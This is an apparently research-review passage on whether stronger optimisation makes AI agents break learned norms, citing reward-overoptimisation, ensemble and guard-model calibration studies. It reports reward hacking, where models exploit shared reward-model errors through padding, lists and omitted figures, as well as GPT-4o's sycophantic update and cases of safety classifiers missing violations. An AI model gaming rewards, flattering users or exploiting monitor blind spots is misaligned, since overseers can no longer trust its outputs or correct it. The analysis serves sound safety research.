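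The learned norms also permitted speeding, because some of the simulated drivers exceeded the speed limit, and the car that relied on the learned model did the same. The written limit prevented this. A written rule can therefore block a violation that the learned model permits, without retraining, provided that somebody has thought of the violation and can define it.

HAVA has no such protection where no written rule applies. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't distinguish antisocial from social behaviour if both are legal and occur in the recordings. If a few recorded couriers had cut through gardens and no rule forbade it, the learned model could classify the shortcut as normal. The robot would then keep its reputation of 1 and collect the full 13 points on every delivery.

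## First dispute: does more optimisation bring more violations?

Any limit on optimisation reduces the agent's task reward. That loss is worth accepting if violations rise whenever an agent optimises harder. If violations depend mainly on the quality of the norm model and the reward model, designers may do better to improve those models and let the agent optimise freely. The most direct evidence comes from language models, where the same amount of extra search raised the violation rate with one reward model and lowered it with another.

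### One filter and two reward models

Wachi and colleagues tested their theory of safety hacking on prompts that ask for harmful content from three public test sets, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. They used 714 prompts for testing and 179 for calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model, wrote 256 responses to each prompt. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, served as the norm model and accepted a response only if its safety score was at least 0.95. The procedure returned the accepted response with the highest reward-model score among $N$ candidates.

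A classifier published with HarmBench stood in for the true norm. A permitted violation is therefore a response that Llama Guard accepted and the HarmBench classifier labelled unsafe. The rates below exclude cases in which no candidate passed the filter.

The main runs used Beaver, the reward model from Safe RLHF. Wachi and colleagues then replaced it with the more recent Skywork-Reward-V2 and kept the responses, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels the same.

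| | $N=1$ | $N=256$, Beaver | $N=256$, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only violations passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| A violation outranked the acceptable responses | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| All permitted violations (rounded separately) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

The first row measures *exposure*, where the procedure has no acceptable response to return. The next row measures *competition*, where both violations and acceptable responses have passed and the best violation scores higher than the best acceptable response. With a single candidate there is no competition, so exposure accounts for all of the 9.1%. With 256 candidates, an acceptable response has nearly always passed too, and exposure falls to 1.6%. The reward model doesn't affect exposure, so the difference between Beaver and Skywork comes entirely from competition.

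More search is therefore not harmful in itself, and the filter's error rate alone doesn't determine how often violations occur. Limiting how strongly the reward steers the choice can even increase violations. Constrained pessimistic sampling, which applies such a limit, returned violations 8.7% of the time with Skywork, compared with 6.8% for unrestricted search. With Beaver, it reduced violations, keeping the rate closer to that of a random choice among the accepted responses.

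The two reward models probably differ in more than accuracy. Beaver scores only helpfulness, so a response that complies fully with a harmful request may well score highly. Skywork learned from general preferences between responses, which probably include some preference against harmful ones. If so, it acts partly as a second norm model, and the experiment shows the benefit of a reward that already reflects norms. A delivery robot's points for parcels and speed are more like Beaver's scores, because they don't reflect norms.

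### How solid is the increase?

Wachi and colleagues repeated the Beaver runs with another filter, ShieldGemma, and set its threshold so that it accepted almost the same share of the calibration responses. The violation rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. The 2.7-point increase isn't much larger than the standard errors of the two rates (1.0 and 1.3 points), but the comparison is somewhat more precise than if the rates had come from separate sets of prompts, because both used the same ones.

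The published percentages also let us work out the counts at $N=256$. The procedure returned a response to 705 of the 714 prompts:

- For 421 prompts, no violation passed the filter, so no reward model could have selected one.
- For 7 prompts, only violations passed.
- For 277 prompts, both kinds passed, and a violation won 97 times.

The reward model could thus affect the outcome on only 39% of the answered prompts. A larger $N$ would probably increase that share, because rare violations would appear for more prompts.

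The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too. If Beaver gives high scores to the kind of response that this classifier wrongly labels unsafe, some of the measured increase isn't real. A separate check makes it less likely that these mistakes explain the whole increase. GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, scored the selected responses from 0 to 1 for being both safe and useful, and with Beaver these scores fell as $N$ grew. But GPT-5 mini also gave lower scores to vague and useless responses, so the fall doesn't measure violations alone.

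### Curves that rise and then fall

Ignoring the filter, selecting the best of $N$ independent samples gives a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is $\ln N-(N-1)/N$. At $N=256$ that is 4.5 nats. A reward model that does well at this divergence may still fail at larger ones.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens over a longer range of optimisation, with a learned reward and no norm model. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons between responses, and smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of them. The researchers then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded the gold model's scores.

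The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$ as the distance from the reference policy, these formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{Best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how much the gold score gains at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

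The researchers chose the Best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

Both sides can cite these curves. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. In the Best-of-N formula, halving $\beta$ doubles the highest gold score and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs, so a better model makes much more optimisation safe. But the curve still has a peak for any $\beta$ above zero. Skywork's falling violation rate at 4.5 nats could be the early part of such a curve.

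Gao and colleagues found that changing the KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given distance from the reference policy, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than Best-of-N for the same change in score, so a KL limit measured with one method doesn't carry over to the other.

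The formula gives an estimate of how much designers would gain by correcting the model as they go. If they retrain the proxy at $k$ equal stages, the final gold score rises by $\beta d\ln k$. This estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, though a quadratic in $d$, the form that Gao and colleagues used for Best-of-N, fitted about equally well.

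All these curves measure average quality. The average can fall because responses become long-winded without breaking any norm, and it can rise even when a few responses contain serious violations.

### How much better data help

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

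$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}.$$

Once $K$ reaches about $\ln M$, more optimisation gains nothing. Collecting more data raises this limit very slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons add only 6.2 nats.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the peak score clearly grows slowly with $M$, though the exact form of that growth is uncertain.

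In the theory, the true reward levels off and never falls. The ideal reward model in the proof scores each response at its expected true reward, given the data. An agent that chooses by these scores receives, on average, the predicted reward, however hard it optimises. Real reward models lack this property, and the true reward rises and then falls as agents optimise against them.

By the same reasoning, a norm model would be safe at any optimisation pressure if $\hat c(s,a)$ were the exact probability of a violation, given everything that influences the agent's choice. An agent that took only acts with an estimate of at most 0.05 would then break norms at most 5% of the time, however strong its task reward. But the agent's choice depends on the task reward, which ordinary norm models don't take into account. Among acts with an estimate of 0.05, those with the highest task reward may be violations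 far more than 5% of the time, as the garden route is. Designers could check for this by measuring the norm model's calibration separately on acts with high task reward, since an average over all acts won't reveal it.

### Two learned rewards at once

The peaks found so far are for a single learned reward, but an agent with a task reward and a norm model optimises two signals. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) asked whether each signal has its own safe limit. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other used a classifier to measure whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. As the ground truth, they used an average of other automatic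 measures of text quality and diversity.

When the researchers trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the turning point the reward's *proxy point*. They also fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards, and its highest point did not coincide with the two separate proxy points. A limit that is safe for one reward alone may therefore be too loose or too strict when the agent optimises both.

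Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to the correlation between the rewards, but the evidence for this is thin. They tested only one pair of rewards, so the correlation never varied. The surface extends between runs that each trained on a single reward, and no run reached the surface's highest point.

Their remedy caps the rewards themselves. In one version, the agent stays as close as it can to the reference policy while each reward has to equal its proxy point,

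$$\max_\pi\ -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[r_i]=\theta_i \text{ for each reward } i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the proxy point of reward $r_i$. A Lagrange multiplier for each reward enforces its constraint. The paper reports better evaluation scores with this kind of constraint. To find the proxy points, however, somebody has to measure the truth during training. For a norm model, that means having people label violations at many combinations of task reward and norm score.

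*The Perfect Blend* draws the related conclusion that one common stopping point is impractical for language models trained on several tasks, because each reward model may have its own flaws.

### Sudden changes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that the violation rate can change abruptly, so a designer who monitors it may not be able to stop in time. They wrote nine faulty rewards for the Atari game Riverraid and for simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes and compared the agents' scores on the faulty and true rewards.

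In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, but agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road. The average speed rose because traffic on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped cars made no progress.

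| Fault in the reward | Rewards tested | True reward fell in larger networks | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals with wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure of a goal, or a goal left out | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measurement in only part of the area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A wrong weight resembles the conditions for a penalised violation, because the reward includes the harm but gives it too little weight. The other faults are closer to the conditions for a permitted violation. Four of those five faults caused harm, compared with one of the four wrong weights. But these numbers are small, and they depend on how one increases optimisation. In Riverraid, a reward with wrong weights did no harm as the networks grew, although longer training on it lowered the true reward.

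The correlation between the faulty and true rewards also mattered. Pairs with a very high correlation showed no harm, and the one pair with a negative correlation was among the worst. Between these extremes, a positive correlation did little to prevent harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a theoretical example of the same problem, in which a reward looks predictive during training but optimising it lowers the share of acceptable outputs.

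Pan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues seem to disagree about the effect of an agent's size. Gao and colleagues compared only two language models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Both models started from human demonstrations. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, larger networks could find strategies that smaller ones never found, such as blocking the slip road. Size may therefore matter less when an agent starts with acceptable behaviour and stays near it, which favours limiting how far it can move from that behaviour.

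A limit on distance can cap the damage, but a large distance doesn't reliably show that an agent is doing harm. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful agents by how much their actions differed from those of a trusted agent. One such detector ranked a harmful agent above a harmless one 88.9% of the time in a traffic simulation, but only 45.2% of the time in the pandemic simulation, slightly worse than guessing.

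All nine rewards were written by hand, so the study shows how agents respond to a faulty target but not how often learned norm models have such faults.

### The GPT-4o update

A commercial case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a signal was outweighed or an error in it was exploited. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

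According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

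Taken at face value, this was an outweighed signal. As with the delivery robot in the bus queue, the model gave responses that one signal penalised and another rewarded more strongly. If so, restoring the old weights would be enough to fix the problem.

But the facts are also consistent with an exploited error. The primary signal may have detected crude flattery but missed subtler kinds, and the user ratings may have pushed the model towards those. OpenAI's tests before the launch can't settle this, because none of the evaluations used to approve the launch tracked sycophancy. The evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

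OpenAI could distinguish the two explanations by using the primary signal to score the old and new models' responses to the same prompts. If the new responses scored lower, the signal penalised sycophancy, but the ratings outweighed that penalty. If they scored as high or higher, the signal didn't penalise sycophancy, and giving it more weight wouldn't have helped. OpenAI's account doesn't include these scores. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update combined several changes. The ratings more likely outweighed the signal, but the main reason to think so is that OpenAI proposes this explanation.

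The update also changed what the model was optimised for, and OpenAI doesn't report whether it trained the model longer or harder. So the case provides little evidence about whether more optimisation with the same signals brings more violations.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies used reinforcement learning to train agents with different weights on the task reward while keeping a learned norm model fixed. Wachi and colleagues kept the norm model fixed but only selected among finished responses. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues had a norm model. Mujtaba and colleagues varied the weight of the norm model in the MACHIAVELLI games, but only after training had ended.

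The weight needs some care. In a weighted sum, multiplying the task reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten, so penalised violations could rise even with a perfect norm model. With a hard filter, multiplying the task reward doesn't change which permitted action is best. A suitable experiment could avoid both problems by training each agent to maximise

$$\mathbb E_\pi[w\,r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

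with a fixed $\beta$ and a filter that blocks every flagged action both in training and in the reference policy $\pi_0$. At $w=0$ the agent stays at the reference policy, and a larger $w$ moves it towards high task reward. Every violation that remains is a permitted one.

The researchers would repeat the whole series with a weak and a strong norm model, and with a task reward that ignores norms and one that partly reflects them. Comparing the results would show whether Skywork's advantage over Beaver came from norms in the reward. People who had no part in training the norm model would label random samples of each agent's behaviour. The researchers would need about 1,100 independent labels per setting to tell a 2% violation rate from a 4% one. They would also need several training runs per setting, because agents from different runs may find different errors in the norm model. Using annotated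 games such as MACHIAVELLI would avoid most of the labelling, but the researchers would have to accept the annotators' standard as the true norm.

If violations rose with $w$ under both norm models, but started rising at a larger $w$ under the stronger one, designers would need a limit on $w$ even with a good model. If violations rose under the weaker norm model but stayed flat under the stronger one, better models could replace limits, at least up to the largest $w$ in the experiment. If violations rose only with the task reward that ignores norms, that would suggest that designers should improve the reward.

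## Second dispute: do uncertainty estimates catch the errors that matter, and at what cost?

Even if violations rise with the weight on the task reward, designers needn't lower that weight. They could instead penalise the agent for acts the norm model is uncertain about, as the second view proposes. This works only if the model is uncertain about the violations it wrongly accepts, because otherwise the penalty for them is close to zero. The penalty must also leave the agent enough acceptable acts to do its job.

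Most of the evidence on uncertainty estimates comes from reward models for language models. In these experiments, a bad response with a high score corresponds to a permitted violation.

### Large gains from five copies

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts and later graded the optimised language model. They trained much smaller reward models on its labels. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, because human annotators disagree roughly that often.

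Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same labels. The models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the data. The researchers tried the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

With Best-of-N and up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never began to fall as $N$ grew under either pessimistic rule, but it did under the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

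In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed. When the agent trained on the mean score, the variance rose to between 2.5 and 3 times its starting value. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%. So in this experiment the ensemble's uncertainty rose as the agent exploited it, as the second view requires.

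### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for errors that an ensemble would miss. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times for each task. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, writing helpful replies, and summarising news articles without adding unsupported claims.

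On familiar data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their disagreement also grew as the researchers optimised a language model against one of them.

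Ensembles improved the results, and improved them more when their members had different pretraining. On Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above an unoptimised one in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble with different pretraining did. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may make some of the same errors. Evaluation with a second judge, which did not have that training, showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

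The language models still exploited errors that all five members made:

- About half of the helpful replies became lists, although only 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. People had preferred only slightly longer summaries.
- News summaries became shorter and left out figures.

Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. An optimised agent can move into a region where every model in the ensemble extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

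The news task comes closest to using a norm model, because a classifier judged whether the article supported each summary. Ensembles helped least on this task. But a short summary without figures may well be accurate, so the agent may have been complying with the norm by saying very little.

### Why both results can be right

The type of ensemble doesn't explain the difference. Coste and colleagues found large gains with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, which should be the weaker kind.

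The labels are a more likely explanation. Coste and colleagues used one gold model both to label the training data and to grade the results, so apart from the random flips, the labels couldn't be wrong. Random flips don't favour any particular kind of response, and they probably affected the five models somewhat differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences for two of their tasks. A slight human preference for longer summaries appears in every ensemble member's training data, so changing the random seed doesn't remove it.

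The studies also measured different things, and an average score can rise a great deal even while half the replies turn into lists. Coste and colleagues still needed a KL penalty for reinforcement learning, so neither study supports relying on an ensemble alone against a strong optimiser.

A norm model's situation is closer to the one with human labels, because any systematic mistake by the labellers reaches every member of the ensemble.

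### What disagreement leaves out

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement can't reveal a shared error. Write the error of judge $j$ as $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ judges and $u_j$ belongs to that judge alone. If these parts are independent, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

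The common part of the error doesn't appear in the second formula, and no other statistic could recover it from the scores. If the true quality of some responses were higher by $h$ and every judge's error on them were lower by $h$, the scores would be exactly the same. Five norm models that give a garden crossing about 0.06 would give the same scores whether the crossing was harmless or they were all wrong, so someone has to check the garden to find out which is true.

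Search makes the error that judges share more harmful. If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score of the best-scoring of $K$ candidates overstates its quality on average by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, apart from any constant offset, where $v$ is the variance of the error in the judges' mean score. If half of each judge's error variance is shared, the bound at $K=256$ is 3.3 standard deviations of a single judge's error with one judge and 2.6 with five. Adding more judges cannot lower it below about 2.4.

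Afrin and Shihab found that four real judge models carried about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would carry less information than two independent ones. The judges may be somewhat more independent than this estimate suggests, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge. They prove that independent mistakes by this reference judge look the same as an error shared by all the judges being measured.

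They also compared ways of combining five judges' scores on 120 primary-school maths test problems, each with 32 candidate answers. About 44 of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. Averaging the scores picked a correct answer for 12 problems, while taking the lowest score and applying an uncertainty penalty each did so for 13. The two pessimistic methods therefore did almost no better than averaging, but the test was far too small to rule out a modest benefit.

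### Distance instead of disagreement

If all members of an ensemble extrapolate the same way, a measure of distance from familiar data might still give a warning. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary responses. The prediction error is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones, so they subtracted it from the reward before choosing a response.

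On the same kind of maths problems, accuracy with 512 candidates rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. Part of this gain comes from preventing a decline, since the unmodified reward model had reached 79.3% with fewer candidates. Yu and colleagues describe the method as less conservative than a limit on the whole distribution.

But ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response gave 80.3%. On a collection of harder reasoning tasks, choosing the most typical response gave 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combined score and 1.7% for the reward model alone. So most of the benefit came from preferring ordinary answers, which works when ordinary answers are usually right. The network learned what the language model ordinarily writes, not what the reward model had seen in training, so the method is close to limiting optimisation one response at a time. For a delivery robot, it would discourage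 crossing gardens if the robot had seldom done so before, but it wouldn't discourage pushing through queues if the robot had always done that.

### Learned safety costs

Learned cost models can also misjudge severity. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) found that a standard cost model trained on comparisons had high accuracy but underestimated the expected cost. The true costs had a heavy tail, with a few very large values, while the learned costs had a roughly symmetric distribution.

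Comparisons record which of two acts is worse but give little information about how much worse. Suppose 95 acts in 100 have a severity of 0 and five have a severity of 20, for an average of 1. A model that rates the five bad acts at 3 and the rest at 0 ranks every pair correctly, but its average is 0.15, so an agent that acted this way would pass a check that limits average severity to 0.2. Five copies of the model trained on the same comparisons would probably make similar underestimates, so their disagreement might not reveal the error.

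Other results favour uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives rewards with high estimated uncertainty less influence in training, and reports better calibration and less reward hacking on three datasets, including the Safe RLHF data. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use a safety classifier's internal representations to predict whether its verdict is wrong. Their method caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed, so a classifier's internal representations can contain information about its errors that its output doesn't show. However, the method learns from examples of such errors, and it was tested on attacks from harm categories held out of its training, not on acts that an agent had found by optimising against the corrected verdict.

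### Does calibration survive?

Risk estimates can be well calibrated on benchmark data. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses a language model's next-word probabilities to estimate the risk of a harmful response. For one model on the Safe RLHF data, the estimated risk differed from the observed frequency of harmful responses by an average of about 2.5 percentage points (the expected calibration error).

Results are worse on less familiar inputs. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested safety classifiers on prompts written to get round a language model's safeguards. One of them, WildGuard, had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. If both numbers describe the same prompts, most of that error must come from too little confidence in correct verdicts. An F1 score that high means at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't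 add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. A pessimistic rule would turn this underconfidence into false alarms.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, found the opposite failure. Their classifier detected toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. After they added noise to the embeddings, accuracy fell to 51.7%, about as good as guessing, while average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. They report that 72% of the errors had a confidence above 80%, though their other figures imply the share was about 80%. Confidence depends only on a score's distance from the line between toxic and harmless, and the noise often pushed scores across that line without leaving them closer to it.

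The noise, meant to imitate an update to the language model, was probably much larger than the paper suggests. The paper describes noise of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, but independent noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions turns an embedding by about 31 degrees under the paper's own formula. The experiment shows that confidence can stay high after a classifier has stopped working, but it doesn't show that small updates cause this.

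Neither study optimised an agent against the classifier. Wachi and colleagues came closer by searching among responses that Llama Guard had given a safety score of at least 0.95. If that score were a calibrated probability, at most 5% of the accepted responses would be unsafe. The HarmBench classifier labelled more than 5% unsafe both before and after selection by either reward model, though some of the excess may arise because the two classifiers define harm differently.

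The agent's own confidence isn't a safe substitute. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that, as reinforcement learning made language models more accurate at maths, their confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A modified training method avoided this.

### The price of caution

Even a norm model that is uncertain in the right places will also be uncertain about many harmless acts. The table shows the results for 10,000 acts, of which 1% are violations, at different rates of recall (the share of violations that the norm model flags) and false alarms. The first two rows use illustrative rates, and the other two use rates that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* measured on 1,000 examples.

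| Norm model | Violations flagged | Violations missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 10% false alarms | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 99% recall, 40% false alarms | 99 | 1 | 3,960 | 2.4% |
| Safe RLHF cost model | 100 | 0 | about 8,970 | 1.1% |
| Its replacement | 98.5 | 1.5 | about 470 | 17% |

Moving from the first row to the second catches nine more violations and adds 2,970 false alarms, or 330 for each additional violation caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much reward the robot loses to each false alarm. If it cancels the delivery, it loses 10 points each time, or 3,300 points for each violation prevented. If it can take another acceptable route worth 3 points less, the loss is 990 points. Losing that much reward is not worthwhile to keep a robot off a lawn, but it may be if the violation could kill someone.

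The Safe RLHF rows show how extreme this can get with a real model. The original cost model prevents 1.5 more violations than its replacement but raises about 8,500 more false alarms. The number of missed violations is uncertain because it is based on eight examples, but the false-alarm rates are not in doubt. Despite its extra caution, the original did not make the trained language model safer than the replacement did.

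Task performance also fell. The frozen agents in the MACHIAVELLI games lost about a third of their points at the mildest setting of the norm model, and the news summaries lost their figures. None of these experiments isolates the loss caused by pessimism about norms. Doing so would require comparing the same norm model with and without the uncertainty penalty.

The recall in the table also applies to violations before the agent is trained. Once a strongly rewarded agent has learned to commit the violations that the norm model misses, recall on its own violations may be close to zero, while its designers still have to deal with the false alarms.

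### Asking a person, or doing nothing

When an act is flagged, the agent can ask a person instead of refusing. The person clears the false alarms and stops the real violations, so a false alarm causes a short delay rather than a lost delivery. At 30 seconds a question, answering the questions from 10,000 acts would take a person nine hours in the first row of the table and about 34 hours in the second. The answers can also serve as training labels, so the number of questions should fall as the norm model improves. Cohen and Hutter proved this for their idealised agent.

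This reply addresses the downsides of uncertainty but not confident errors. If a robot's estimate for the garden is 0.06 and its five norm models agree, it has no reason to ask. A person who sees eleven false alarms for every real violation may also start approving everything.

Ensemble disagreement also does not clearly help in choosing what to ask human labelers. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used it to choose which pairs of summaries people should label and found no significant improvement. On artificial data, where the researchers knew exactly how random the labels were, the estimated uncertainty was only weakly correlated with the model's error. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the ensemble members shared their pretraining, so a more varied ensemble might do better.

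The agent can also abstain without asking anyone. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a method that monitors a classifier's scores for signs that the inputs have changed. After an alarm, the method adjusts how readily the classifier withholds a verdict, to try to restore the intended error rate. The paper reports that this adjustment has no guarantee and often failed in its tests. Abstaining also has to be safe. It usually is for a language model, but often isn't for a vehicle in the middle of a junction.

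### A test on the violations that agents find

The dispute depends on how uncertain a norm model is about the violations it permits an optimised agent to commit. None of these studies measured this, and neither average calibration nor the error rate on a fixed set of attacks provides it.

Researchers could get a first answer from the data that Wachi and colleagues have already collected. With Beaver, about 95 of the 714 test prompts ended in a violation that Llama Guard had accepted. Researchers could run several differently pretrained safety classifiers on all the accepted responses and set the uncertainty threshold so that it flags 5% of those that are actually acceptable. Then they would count how many of those violations it flags, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

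They would then have to repeat the selection with the flagged responses removed, because the first count covers only errors that an agent exploits when nothing penalises uncertainty. Selecting responses by the pessimistic score will favour errors the classifiers share. Repeating the selection needs no new responses, and the HarmBench labels already exist, though people should check a sample of them. A full version would retrain an agent by reinforcement learning on the pessimistic score and have people label its behaviour.

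If the threshold flagged most of the violations in the first count and few new ones replaced them in the second, uncertainty estimates would be working as described in the second view. If other violations replaced them, pessimism would only have moved the agent to shared errors, and designers would need labels or a limit on optimisation. If the threshold flagged only about 5% of the violations in the first count, the same share as for acceptable responses, the uncertainty estimates would add only false alarms.
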